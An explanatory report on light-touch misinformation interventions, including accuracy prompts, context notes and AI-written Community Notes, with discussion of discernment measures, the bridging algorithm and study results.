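# Can light-touch AI interventions improve what people believe and share?

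## What light-touch interventions are and how their success is measured

A light-touch intervention is a prompt, note, flag or question meant to improve people's judgment of what they read, without removing posts, banning accounts or otherwise limiting what they can believe and share. Psychologists and social media companies developed most of the designs without AI, as a mild response to misinformation (false or misleading content), and AI tools now copy them. Researchers disagree about why the designs work. Some think a reminder about accuracy is enough. Others think the information in the message makes the difference, or that questions help people more than answers do. Sceptics think the effects are too small to matter.

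The simplest design is the accuracy prompt, a short message that makes a person think about whether content is true without saying which content is false. It typically asks the user to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline. A context note is a short, sourced text attached to a post to correct it or add what it leaves out. For example, if people are sharing a photograph from a 2015 conflict as yesterday's news, a note might give the correct year and link to the original. A flag is a label that gives a verdict and little else, such as "False information reviewed by independent fact-checkers", an example from the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025). A reflective question asks readers to assess the content themselves, for instance by explaining how they know that a headline is true or false.

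None of this requires AI, since a platform can write one prompt and show it to everybody. But a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can write a separate text for every post, choose when to show it, tailor the wording to the user, and reply to what the user says. Replying is probably the biggest change, because a user who objects that the claim came from a doctor can't get an answer from a fixed flag. These abilities also make the intervention harder to test. Experimenters know exactly what every participant saw if they study a fixed banner, but with a chatbot each participant reads something different, and some of it may be wrong.

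### Nudges and boosts

Many light-touch interventions are nudges. In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Avoiding it must also take little effort or money. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The term first covered things like default settings and the order of items in a list. It later included "educative" nudges such as warnings, reminders and disclosures, and prompts and flags are of this kind.

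Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, review the main alternative to nudging. A boost teaches a skill that people keep and can use on their own. Its purpose must be visible to them, and they can decline to take part. Their example for misinformation is training in lateral reading, a habit of professional fact-checkers, who leave a web page to search for what other people say about its source instead of studying the page closely. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, in *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation*, catalogue nine types of intervention, including both nudges and boosts.

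A nudge and a boost can look identical on a screen. The question "How do you know this is true?" is a nudge if it makes someone pause over one post, and a boost if they start asking themselves the same question. A nudge succeeds if people judge or share better while it is in front of them, but a boost succeeds only if the improvement lasts after it is removed. A company that sells an AI tool as a way to teach critical thinking should therefore give its customers evidence that the improvement lasts after people stop using the tool.

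### Believing and sharing

People share things they have not judged to be true. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19 to 853 American users of Facebook or Twitter. They asked one randomly chosen group whether each headline was accurate and the other group whether they would consider sharing it. Whether a headline was true made a sizeable difference to the accuracy answers (0.66 standard deviations) but only a slight difference to the sharing answers (0.12). For the false headlines, 32% more people were willing to share them than rated them accurate.

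*A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, describes a starker case from earlier research on political news. American Democrats and Republicans told true items from false ones quite well when researchers asked them to judge truth, but no better than chance when asked what they would share.

The gap between what people believe and what they share is not fixed, however. In a study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, participants were more willing to share debunked claims that they had wrongly judged to be true. They judged each claim before deciding whether to share it, which may itself have made them think about accuracy. So the findings may well be compatible, with people relying on their judgment of a claim much more when they have just made it. Tests of an intervention therefore need to measure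 belief and sharing separately.

### Discernment and response bias

Counting only how much false content people believe or share is a misleading way to measure an intervention's success, as Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. Someone who distrusts all news will reject true stories about vaccines as well as false ones. Because true news is far more common online than false news, a message that spreads general distrust could do more harm than good and still appear to succeed by this measure.

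They recommend measuring discernment instead, which is how much more a person believes, or shares, true items than false ones. The simplest version subtracts the rate for false items from the rate for true ones. In an example from Pennycook and colleagues, someone who shares 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If that person shared 12 of the false ones, the score would be −0.2.

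Subtraction still hides something. A person can become more reluctant about everything, and the score alone won't reveal it. Researchers therefore borrow signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It turns the two rates into two separate measures. Let H be the rate at which people share true items and F the rate at which they share false ones (or, in a study of belief, the rates at which they call them accurate). Then:

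d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell) curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 30% becomes −0.52. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is discernment. Zero means that people treat true and false items the same, and higher is better. The second, c, is response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject items whether or not they are true. According to *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, a research plan registered in 2024, a rise in d′ between an untreated control group and a treated group means that people have become better at telling true from false, while a rise in c means that they have become more sceptical of true and false items alike.

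Suppose a control group shares 40% of the true items it sees and 30% of the false ones, and researchers try two treatments.

| Group | True items shared | False items shared | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Treatment A | 40% | 27% | 13 points | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Treatment B | 36% | 27% | 9 points | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Both treatments cut false sharing by a tenth, so a company could advertise either one with the same claim, but only A improves discernment. B makes people share a tenth less of everything, which lowers d′ only slightly and raises c. The number of true stories withheld for each false one depends on the mix of true and false items in the feed. Under treatment B, a user who sees 95 true items for every 5 false ones withholds about 25 true stories for each false one.

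A high c is acceptable in itself when the outcome is sharing, because nobody has a duty to pass on half of what they read, and most people are choosier about sharing than about believing. The important question is whether the treatment moved c without moving d′.

Even the choice of formula can change the verdict on a treatment. Guay and colleagues point out that researchers may compare the sharing of true and false items by subtraction or by ratio. Treatment B is slightly harmful by subtraction but exactly neutral by ratio, because the control and treated groups both share four true items for every three false ones (given equal numbers of each to choose from).

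Rating scales create another problem. Many studies ask people to rate items from 1 to 7, then subtract the average rating for false items from the average for true ones. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that the result depends heavily on how people use the scale. Higham had a similar experience when marking essays. After moving from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, Higham had to lower a whole batch of marks without thinking any worse of the essays. In the paper's model, participants' ability to tell true from false stays constant, but the difference in average ratings rises from 1.0 to 2.2 because they give more 1s and 7s. The paper recommends a measure that uses only how true and false items rank against each other.

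Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they meet it, often through a short video or an online game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments with such games in 2023 and concluded that players had become more reluctant to accept anything, with no gain in discernment. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, later analysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants and found that discernment improved and response bias did not increase. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, considered interventions on individuals more broadly and judged it still unclear whether they improve discernment or just add scepticism.

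Gawronski and colleagues propose adding a third measure, for myside bias, the habit of accepting claims more readily when they fit what one already thinks. They calculate c separately for congenial and uncongenial items and take the difference. An intervention could reduce that difference, and with it the acceptance of false claims, without changing d′. Researchers can detect this only if they include both true and false items that favour each side.

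### Relative and absolute effects

A result can sound trivial or dramatic depending on what it is a percentage of. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their group's experiments on accuracy prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average intention to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt, and the prompt lowered it by 0.034. That is 3.4 points on a hundred-point scale, or a 10% reduction. In the same experiments, discernment rose by 0.038, which is a 72% increase because it was only 0.053 without a prompt.

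Relative figures are useful for comparing interventions that start from similar baselines. Absolute figures are better for judging what would change if a platform adopted an intervention, because you can multiply them by the number of posts. For example, Treatment A in the table prevents 3 shares for every 100 times a user sees a false item.

Small absolute effects are also hard to detect. If each group in the example made only a thousand independent sharing decisions about false items, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more roughly one time in seven. Much of the evidence therefore comes from very large experiments or from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

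### Which outcomes prove most

Stated intention to share is the weakest evidence that an intervention works. Participants who say they would share a headline have no followers watching, face no consequences for their answer, and may have guessed what the researchers hope to see. Pennycook and colleagues defend the measure by noting that headlines survey participants say they would share do receive more shares on Twitter. That is a fair reason to think stated intentions reflect which headlines are popular, but it is weaker evidence that a message that lowers intentions by a tenth would lower real sharing by as much.

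Actual sharing is a better measure because it happens among real friends and distractions, but it doesn't show what people believe. Belief measured days or weeks later shows that an effect lasted, though a person may only have remembered the verdict on one particular claim.

The most demanding outcome is unaided accuracy, which is how well a person judges new items without the AI. Someone who copies a reliable assistant's verdicts will score very well while using it, but may score no better than before without it. Researchers can therefore only tell whether a person's own judgment has improved by testing them without the assistant.

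*A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) points out that an intervention may affect one of these outcomes but leave others unchanged, or affect them in unintended ways. Not every intervention has to pass the hardest test. A platform that only wants fewer false posts in circulation can reasonably judge an intervention by its effect on actual sharing, as long as it also tracks the sharing of true posts.

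### How well people judge news without help

People already judge news better than the public debate about "fake news" suggests, and interventions have to improve on that baseline. To measure how people judge news in neutral conditions, without any intervention, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 effect sizes from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and 298 of the 303 effect sizes were in that direction. Among the roughly 42,000 participants whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true items higher than false ones overall.

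Participants tended to err more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Pfänder and Altay measured how far people's ratings of each fell from a perfect score, and the errors on true news were larger by 0.32 standard deviations. This effect is small and varied a good deal between people, with about 59% leaning towards doubt and 35% towards credulity. People told true news from false about equally well whether or not a story suited their political side, but they were more sceptical of stories that didn't.

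If this is right, many interventions aim at the smaller problem, belief in false news. Most of the news people see is true, so rejecting true stories may distort beliefs more than accepting the occasional false one. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news.

The finding about discernment looks solid, though it probably overstates how well people discern, because the experimenters asked participants whether each item was accurate and a social media feed doesn't. The finding about doubt is shakier, because it seems to depend on which stories researchers choose. Most studies took their false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. In three American papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had people rate them soon afterwards. Those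 10,170 participants discerned less well and leaned towards credulity. Readers also need help most with fresh news that no fact-checker has yet examined.

Still, most people in these experiments could tell true news from false when asked, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for much of the false news that people share, at least the kind that fact-checkers catch. Pfänder and Altay suggest looking to motivation and attention instead, and accuracy prompts are designed to reduce inattention.

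## The case for accuracy reminders

The psychologist Gordon Pennycook, the behavioural scientist David Rand and their colleagues argue that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share. If they are right, a short reminder to consider accuracy should be enough, because most people already prefer not to spread falsehoods. A platform wouldn't have to teach its users anything or persuade them to care about the truth.

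### Why a reminder might be enough

The case for accuracy reminders starts from the gap, described earlier, between what people judge to be accurate and what they are willing to share. Epstein and colleagues found this gap again in the spring of 2020 (*Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, 2021). Participants who judged accuracy called 40.9% of the false headlines accurate, but a separate group was willing to share 48.3% of them.

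People might share false headlines because they believe them, because they don't care about the truth, or because they care but are thinking about something else, such as whether a headline is funny. False belief surely accounts for some of the sharing, but it can't explain why people would share more false headlines than they believe. Most participants in Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues' *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021) said it was important to share only accurate news, which fits badly with indifference. But people can easily say this without meaning it, so the inattention explanation needed a better test.

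Accuracy prompts remind people to think about accuracy without telling them anything about the headlines they are going to see. A prompt shouldn't help people who sincerely believe a false headline, or influence people who don't care whether it's true. If prompts change what people share, at least some of those people must already have known enough to judge the headlines and preferred to share accurate ones, but not acted on that knowledge and preference.

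Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, express the idea as a "limited-attention utility model", in which people weigh only those features of a post that have their attention. A simplified version fits on one line:

V = g + a × w × (p − t)

V is the appeal of sharing a headline, and the person shares it if V is above zero. The term g covers every other reason to share, such as humour or politics. The person's own estimate of how likely the headline is to be true is p, and t is the level at which that estimate counts neither for nor against sharing. The weight w is how much the person cares about accuracy, and a is how much attention they are paying to it. A reminder raises a and leaves everything else alone, so it changes the appeal of sharing by

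ΔV = Δa × w × (p − t)

This is negative only if p is below t. A reminder should therefore reduce sharing only for headlines the person already doubts, and reduce it most for the ones they doubt most. The reminder has no effect if w is zero.

For example, suppose a reader sees a funny headline (g = 0.2) that they think is probably false (p = 0.2), with w = 1 and t = 0.5. If they pay little attention to accuracy (a = 0.2), V is 0.14 and they share it. A reminder that raises a to 0.8 lowers V to −0.04, so they don't share it. But if the same reader believes the headline (p = 0.7), the reminder raises V from 0.24 to 0.36. The formula doesn't include whether the headline is true, so a reminder improves discernment only to the extent that people doubt false headlines more than true ones.

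### The experiments

Researchers usually run the test as an online survey. The treated group first rates one unrelated headline, while the control group skips this step. Everyone then sees a series of true and false headlines formatted as Facebook posts and says how likely they would be to share each one. The false headlines come from fact-checking sites and the true ones from mainstream news outlets.

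Pennycook and Rand list three early experiments that their group ran in the autumn of 2017, each with about 850 to 1,250 Americans and headlines about politics. In March 2020 they repeated the design with 855 people and headlines about COVID-19. The COVID-19 experiment was published first, in the 2020 paper by Pennycook and colleagues, and two of the 2017 experiments followed in *Nature* a year later. Both papers reported that people who had rated the accuracy of a single headline became more discerning about what they would share.

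In a study of 9,070 American social media users, Epstein and colleagues compared several ways to bring accuracy to mind other than rating a headline.

| Prompt | What participants saw | Change in sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | One unrelated headline to rate for accuracy | About +50% |
| Importance | A question about how important it is to them to share only accurate news | About +50% |
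| Tips | Four short tips for spotting false news | About +50% |
| Long evaluation | A series of unrelated headlines to rate, with feedback on each answer | About +100% |
| Norms | A statement that most other people think accuracy matters | No significant change |

In absolute terms, 50% here means 3 percentage points and 100% means 6. Epstein and colleagues think the near-tie between the first three prompts shows how they work. The tips contain advice and the evaluation prompt doesn't, but the tips did no better, so the advice itself probably added little. The long evaluation complicates this slightly because it both reminded people of accuracy several times and told them which of their answers were wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra reminders from that of the feedback.

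The largest body of evidence is Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis of 20 American survey experiments with 26,863 participants. They included every experiment their group had run from 2017 to 2020 that met fixed criteria, and 11 of the 20 were unpublished, so selective publication can't explain the size of the average effect. Intentions to share false headlines fell by 10%. Intentions to share true headlines barely changed (a rise of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be chance), so the prompts didn't work by making people share less of everything. Asking people to rate the accuracy of a single headline raised discernment by 60%. Combining that with further ratings or other prompts raised it by 101%, though the two figures come from partly different experiments.

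The effect lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines, with only weak evidence that it was stronger for the first four. It was close to zero among the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. That makes sense, since a reminder can only work if people notice it, but the researchers measured attention after showing the prompt, which makes this comparison less reliable.

One group ran all 20 experiments, which is the obvious weakness of this evidence. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021), a study by an outside team, found no effect in its first sample and a small one after adding a second.

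In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested the design beyond the United States with 34,286 social media users. Each saw 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. One group judged the headlines' accuracy, and a second said how likely they would be to share them. A third answered the sharing questions after rating an unrelated headline, and a fourth after reading the four tips. The pooled estimate of the effect on sharing discernment was 0.171 for the headline rating and 0.076 for the tips, or roughly 17% and 8%, going by the paper's charts. These percentages look much smaller than the American ones, which start from a very low baseline.

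Even so, participants in every country thought the tips were the more helpful of the two. A company that asks its users which intervention they find useful could easily pick the weaker one.

Neither project compared reminders with the full range of alternatives. The largest attempt to do so is *Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy", which tests many interventions in the same setting. Its 33,233 American participants saw true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics, and the nine interventions included accuracy nudges, literacy tips, inoculation and debunking. A wide variety of them improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. The paper concludes that interventions can achieve this through different psychological mechanisms. That supports the view that reminders can help, but not the stronger view that inattention is the main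 problem.

More accurate beliefs are also a poor test of the inattention account. Researchers measure belief by asking whether a headline is accurate, and that question already prompts people to think about accuracy. If the account is right, a reminder shown beforehand should add little.

### Does inattention explain the results?

The evidence supports the prediction about doubted headlines. In 15 experiments in the meta-analysis, Pennycook and Rand compared the reminder's effect on each headline with how accurate other people thought the headline was. The two rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). Arechar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 across their 45 headlines. The less plausible a headline seemed, the more the reminder reduced people's willingness to share it.

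The account also explains why reminders didn't increase the sharing of true headlines. Many of the true headlines in these studies were ambiguous, and in some studies only about 60% of participants thought they were accurate. A reminder shouldn't have much effect on the sharing of headlines that people rate near the middle of the accuracy scale. Pennycook and Rand expect that a reminder would increase the sharing of obviously true headlines, which would be valuable given how much true news people doubt.

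Arechar and colleagues report that the reminder worked best in countries with the widest gap between judging and sharing, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker support than it looks, because they calculated both quantities by subtracting the same number, the discernment of the untreated sharing group. If that group scored low by chance in one country, both the gap and the reminder's effect would look large there, so some of the correlation is probably an artifact of the calculation. The same problem affects the meta-analysis's finding that prompts help most where untreated participants are least discerning. It doesn't affect the main results, because the accuracy ratings came from different people.

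Even the headline results could have other explanations. Participants who have just rated a headline for accuracy may guess that the researchers want them to avoid false news, and so not share headlines they doubt, which is also what the inattention account predicts. Arechar and colleagues reply that the tips openly tell people to be careful, so a wish to please should have made the tips work better than the headline rating, but they worked about half as well. This is a good answer, although it would be more convincing if the two prompts had differed only in how obvious they made the researchers' aim.

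A reminder might make people care more about accuracy, rather than drawing their attention to a concern they already had. In the formula, attention and caring appear only as the product a × w, so measuring sharing alone can't show which of them changed. The importance question asks people to state a commitment to accuracy, yet its effect was modest and no better than that of rating a headline. Epstein and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that reminders make people care more. The distinction matters little to a platform, but the theory's claim that a reminder only helps people act on their own preferences depends on it.

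### What AI could change

Accuracy prompts already work without AI. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says a major advantage of nudges is that platforms can add them fairly easily and users don't have to opt in. AI could improve on a fixed prompt by changing when it appears, how it is worded and whom it addresses.

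Timing is probably the most promising of these. In the surveys, the reminder comes immediately before the sharing questions. On a real platform, someone may scroll for an hour between seeing a reminder and sharing something, and in trials on Facebook and Twitter, reminders have only slightly reduced the sharing of low-quality content. An AI system could show the reminder when the user is about to share.

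However, it would need a rule for choosing when to show the reminder. If it shows the reminder only on posts that it suspects are false, users will soon learn that a reminder means "probably false". The platform would then again be deciding what is true, which accuracy prompts were meant to avoid. A better rule would be based on signs of distraction, not on whether a post is true. Pennycook and Rand suggest that emotional or moralising content may draw attention away from accuracy, and a language model can recognise heated language without checking facts. It could also respond to users' behaviour, such as sharing an article that they haven't opened.

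A model can also write as many versions of a reminder as a platform wants. Epstein and colleagues advise platforms to rotate their prompts because people stop noticing a banner that never changes, and their results suggest that quite different wordings can work about equally well. Some alternatives may work better. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) compared existing nudges with messages based on techniques people use to manage their feelings. Among people who had said they would share a piece of disinformation, messages that used distraction led to less sharing than the existing nudges did, while messages about taking another person's perspective did no better. The comparison covers only disinformation, so the distraction messages might reduce sharing of true posts just as much.

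The case for tailoring is less clear, because few studies directly test AI-written accuracy reminders and the nearest ones mostly add information to the reminder. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants received personalised replies from a chatbot about statements they had rated. Their ratings moved towards the correct answer by 0.35 on the study's scale, compared with 0.1 in the control group. But the replies were about the statements themselves, so the result supports providing information more than it supports reminders. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) reports a survey experiment on saving water and energy with 1,416 valid responses. Its AI-powered messages contained everything in the traditional ones, plus conservation tips and estimates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tailoring.

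*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, describes the evidence on tailored messages as mixed. Some experiments have found that messages matched to a person's values or personality beat generic ones, while other large studies found little benefit over a strong generic message. Nearly all of this evidence concerns arguments. A reminder offers much less to tailor, because "Is this accurate?" is a reasonable question to ask anyone.

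Targeting the content of a reminder is also risky. *Good news or bad news?* (2025) tested a prompt telling high-school students that positive stories are more likely to be misinformation. The students became considerably less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones. The paper argues that this trade-off is acceptable because misinformation does more harm. That may be right for some topics, but in a feed of mostly true items, the prompt could still prevent more shares of true stories than of false ones. The prompt was also more than a reminder, since it told students which kind of story to doubt. A language model that wrote thousands of targeted prompts would make a claim of this kind in each one, and every claim would need to be right.

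### What a reminder cannot do

Some people share false news knowing that it is false. Pennycook and Rand accept that hostility towards political opponents and what psychologists call a "need for chaos" contribute to the problem. For these people w is close to zero when they share, so paying more attention to accuracy does not change what they share. Whether this is more common on one side of politics is a separate dispute.

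The theory applies even less well to people who sincerely believe false claims. In Epstein and colleagues' study, participants judged false headlines to be accurate about 41% of the time, and a reminder gives someone who believes a headline no reason to hesitate. Arechar and colleagues found that participants in India believed false headlines more than twice as much as participants in Britain did, and they conclude that accuracy prompts are unlikely to help with false claims that are widely believed. If the formula is right, a reminder could even make believers slightly more willing to share a false claim, because they think it is accurate and have just been reminded to consider accuracy.

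People who stop to ask whether a claim is accurate will correctly answer yes if it is true but misleading. For example, a headline reporting a real death shortly after a vaccination may be accurate in every word and still leave readers with a false idea of the risk. Arechar and colleagues used only clear-cut true and false statements, and they list misleading claims among the things still to be tested.

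People need a reason to change their minds, and a reminder may help them use it. The Smith School of Business's *Can this new way to fight misinformation work* describes an experiment in which researchers first had some participants unscramble words related to truth and deception, to put them in a critical frame of mind. They also gave some participants evidence about the claims they were judging. Neither the word task nor high-quality evidence was enough alone, but together they significantly improved people's judgment. The word task also made lower-quality, computer-generated evidence substantially more effective.

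## The case for AI-written context notes

Supporters of context notes think that sincere false belief, which reminders can't correct, is a bigger problem than inattention. They think people mostly lack a particular fact, such as the date of a photograph, and will judge a post better once they have it. Professional fact-checkers can't supply those facts quickly enough. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study which found that, during the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared. AI can search for sources and draft notes much faster than people can, and for far more posts.

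The main test of this idea is Community Notes, a programme in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write context notes and other users rate them. It began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, and since late 2022 everyone has been able to see the best-rated notes beneath posts. Meta has since adopted a similar system, and YouTube and TikTok have tested their own. In September 2025 X admitted the first AI writers, automated accounts that draft notes for human raters to judge. Nathan Young reported in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) that one team's notes had received over 700,000 views in three weeks.

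Some evidence suggests that the explanation in a note matters. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) found that people trust notes that explain why a post is misleading more than they trust flags that give no context.

### How a note reaches readers

The process usually starts when somebody doubts a post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme for X, describes how it works for AI writers. Users can formally request a note, and X also counts indirect signals, such as a reply asking its chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Human contributors can write about any post, but AI writers have to pick from lists of posts that users have queried. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, and several people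 have requested a note on each of them. The longest has about 24,000, including posts that only one person has questioned. Posts reach the longest list sooner, at a median age of about three hours instead of ten, but X opens it only to AI writers with a good record.

A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. The checks test whether the links work, whether the language is abusive, and whether each note addresses the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

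Contributors then rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide everything, so X uses a bridging algorithm, which displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm relies on matrix factorisation, a technique for finding hidden patterns in a large table of ratings. Its core is one formula:

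predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, which on X corresponds closely to politics, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. The note's slant is f_n. If the rater and note lean the same way, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, the approval that neither generosity nor shared politics can explain. The computer chooses all these numbers together so that the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

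For example, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and everyone has a viewpoint of −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ten people rate note A. All eight on the left find it helpful, and the two on the right don't. Ten other people, five from each side, rate note B, and four on each side find it helpful. Both notes have 80% support. But the formula fits note A's ratings exactly with a slant of −0.5 and a score of only 0.3, so note A fails. Note B gets a slant of 0 and a score of 0.6.

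Even B would have to wait, because the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that the effect is the same as averaging in about nine extra ratings that count for nothing:

final score ≈ raw score × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings. With ten ratings, B's 0.6 shrinks to 0.32. It reaches 0.40 only when it has 18 ratings, if the new ones are as favourable as the old. This protects readers from notes that a few friends have praised, but it also delays good notes or stops them from appearing at all.

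X displays only about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were still waiting and had failed only the score test. About a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will get them, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after their first day. Writing notes faster therefore can't help much unless people also rate more notes or X requires fewer ratings per note.

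Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight separate measures, than the ratings of several notes that X has already displayed. In a test on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's algorithm displayed. It would have missed about a quarter of the notes that X displayed. For notes that both systems displayed, it would have been faster by a median of less than an hour.

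### What displayed notes do to a post's spread

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. To estimate how far each of these would have spread without a note, the researchers combined several posts whose notes X never displayed, weighting them so that the mixture had grown in the same way as the post until its note appeared. They then compared the post with the mixture over the next 48 hours.

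| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ so much because most engagement came before the note. When a note appeared within 12 hours of the post, total reposts fell by about 25%. When the note took 47 hours or more, total reposts fell by 0.1%. These late notes seem to have drawn some new attention to old posts, since later views and replies rose.

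Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in a larger study that used a different method, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They collected data on 237,180 posts and matched each post that had a displayed note with a similar one that didn't. Notes cut reposts by 61.2% after they were displayed, but cut total reposts by only 14.9%. Half of the reposts that posts with notes received in their first 36 hours came within about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. The researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Users also had 94% higher odds of deleting a post if it had a displayed note.

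An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no measurable reduction in engagement with misinformation after X expanded the programme, and suggested that notes might have appeared too late. The results are compatible, because a note can work well on the posts that get one in time and still make little difference across the whole site.

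The later reductions are several times larger than the 10% fall in sharing intentions that Pennycook and Rand found with accuracy prompts. The comparison isn't fair, though, because a note appears on one post that people have already identified as misleading, whereas a prompt has to affect every post that follows it.

The fall in reposts may also reflect embarrassment rather than new information, since a note shows readers that other people have spotted the error. Slaughter and colleagues accept that users may only have become less willing to show support in public. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by 68% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 59% among people who had. Strangers may have learned more from the note or felt less loyalty to the author. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a note that gives reasons with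 an equally prominent one stating only that other users dispute the post.

### AI-written and human-written notes

If timing and coverage limit context notes, AI should help, as long as raters accept what it writes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested this by running an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The study compared these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same group of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell which notes were written by AI.

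The writer worked in stages. One language model searched the web and X for evidence. A second decided whether the post needed a note, and declined to write one about 36% of the time, mostly because readers were unlikely to find the post misleading. Otherwise it wrote the note, and software checked the links, length and tone.

The AI notes received better ratings than the human notes. Among raters in the political centre, they scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, where human notes averaged roughly 0.79. The gap looks smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

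The advantage also depended on politics. It was about 0.10 among left-leaning raters, the same as in the centre, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker's main model uses each rater's exact viewpoint, f, instead of three groups:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage of AI notes is 0.10 for a rater at −0.5 but 0.01 for one at +0.5, and it turns negative beyond about +0.55. The model therefore predicts that strongly right-leaning raters prefer human notes, though such a simple curve may fit poorly at the extremes. Even so, Li and Bakker's conclusion that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum is only barely true on the right, which matters because the bridging algorithm needs support from both sides.

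Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Their AI writer couldn't access a post until enough users had queried it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the median human note had 51 while the median AI note had 22. Under the formula for the final score, a note with a raw score of 0.55 would end up at 0.47 with 51 ratings, which is enough for display, but at 0.39 with 22 ratings, which isn't.

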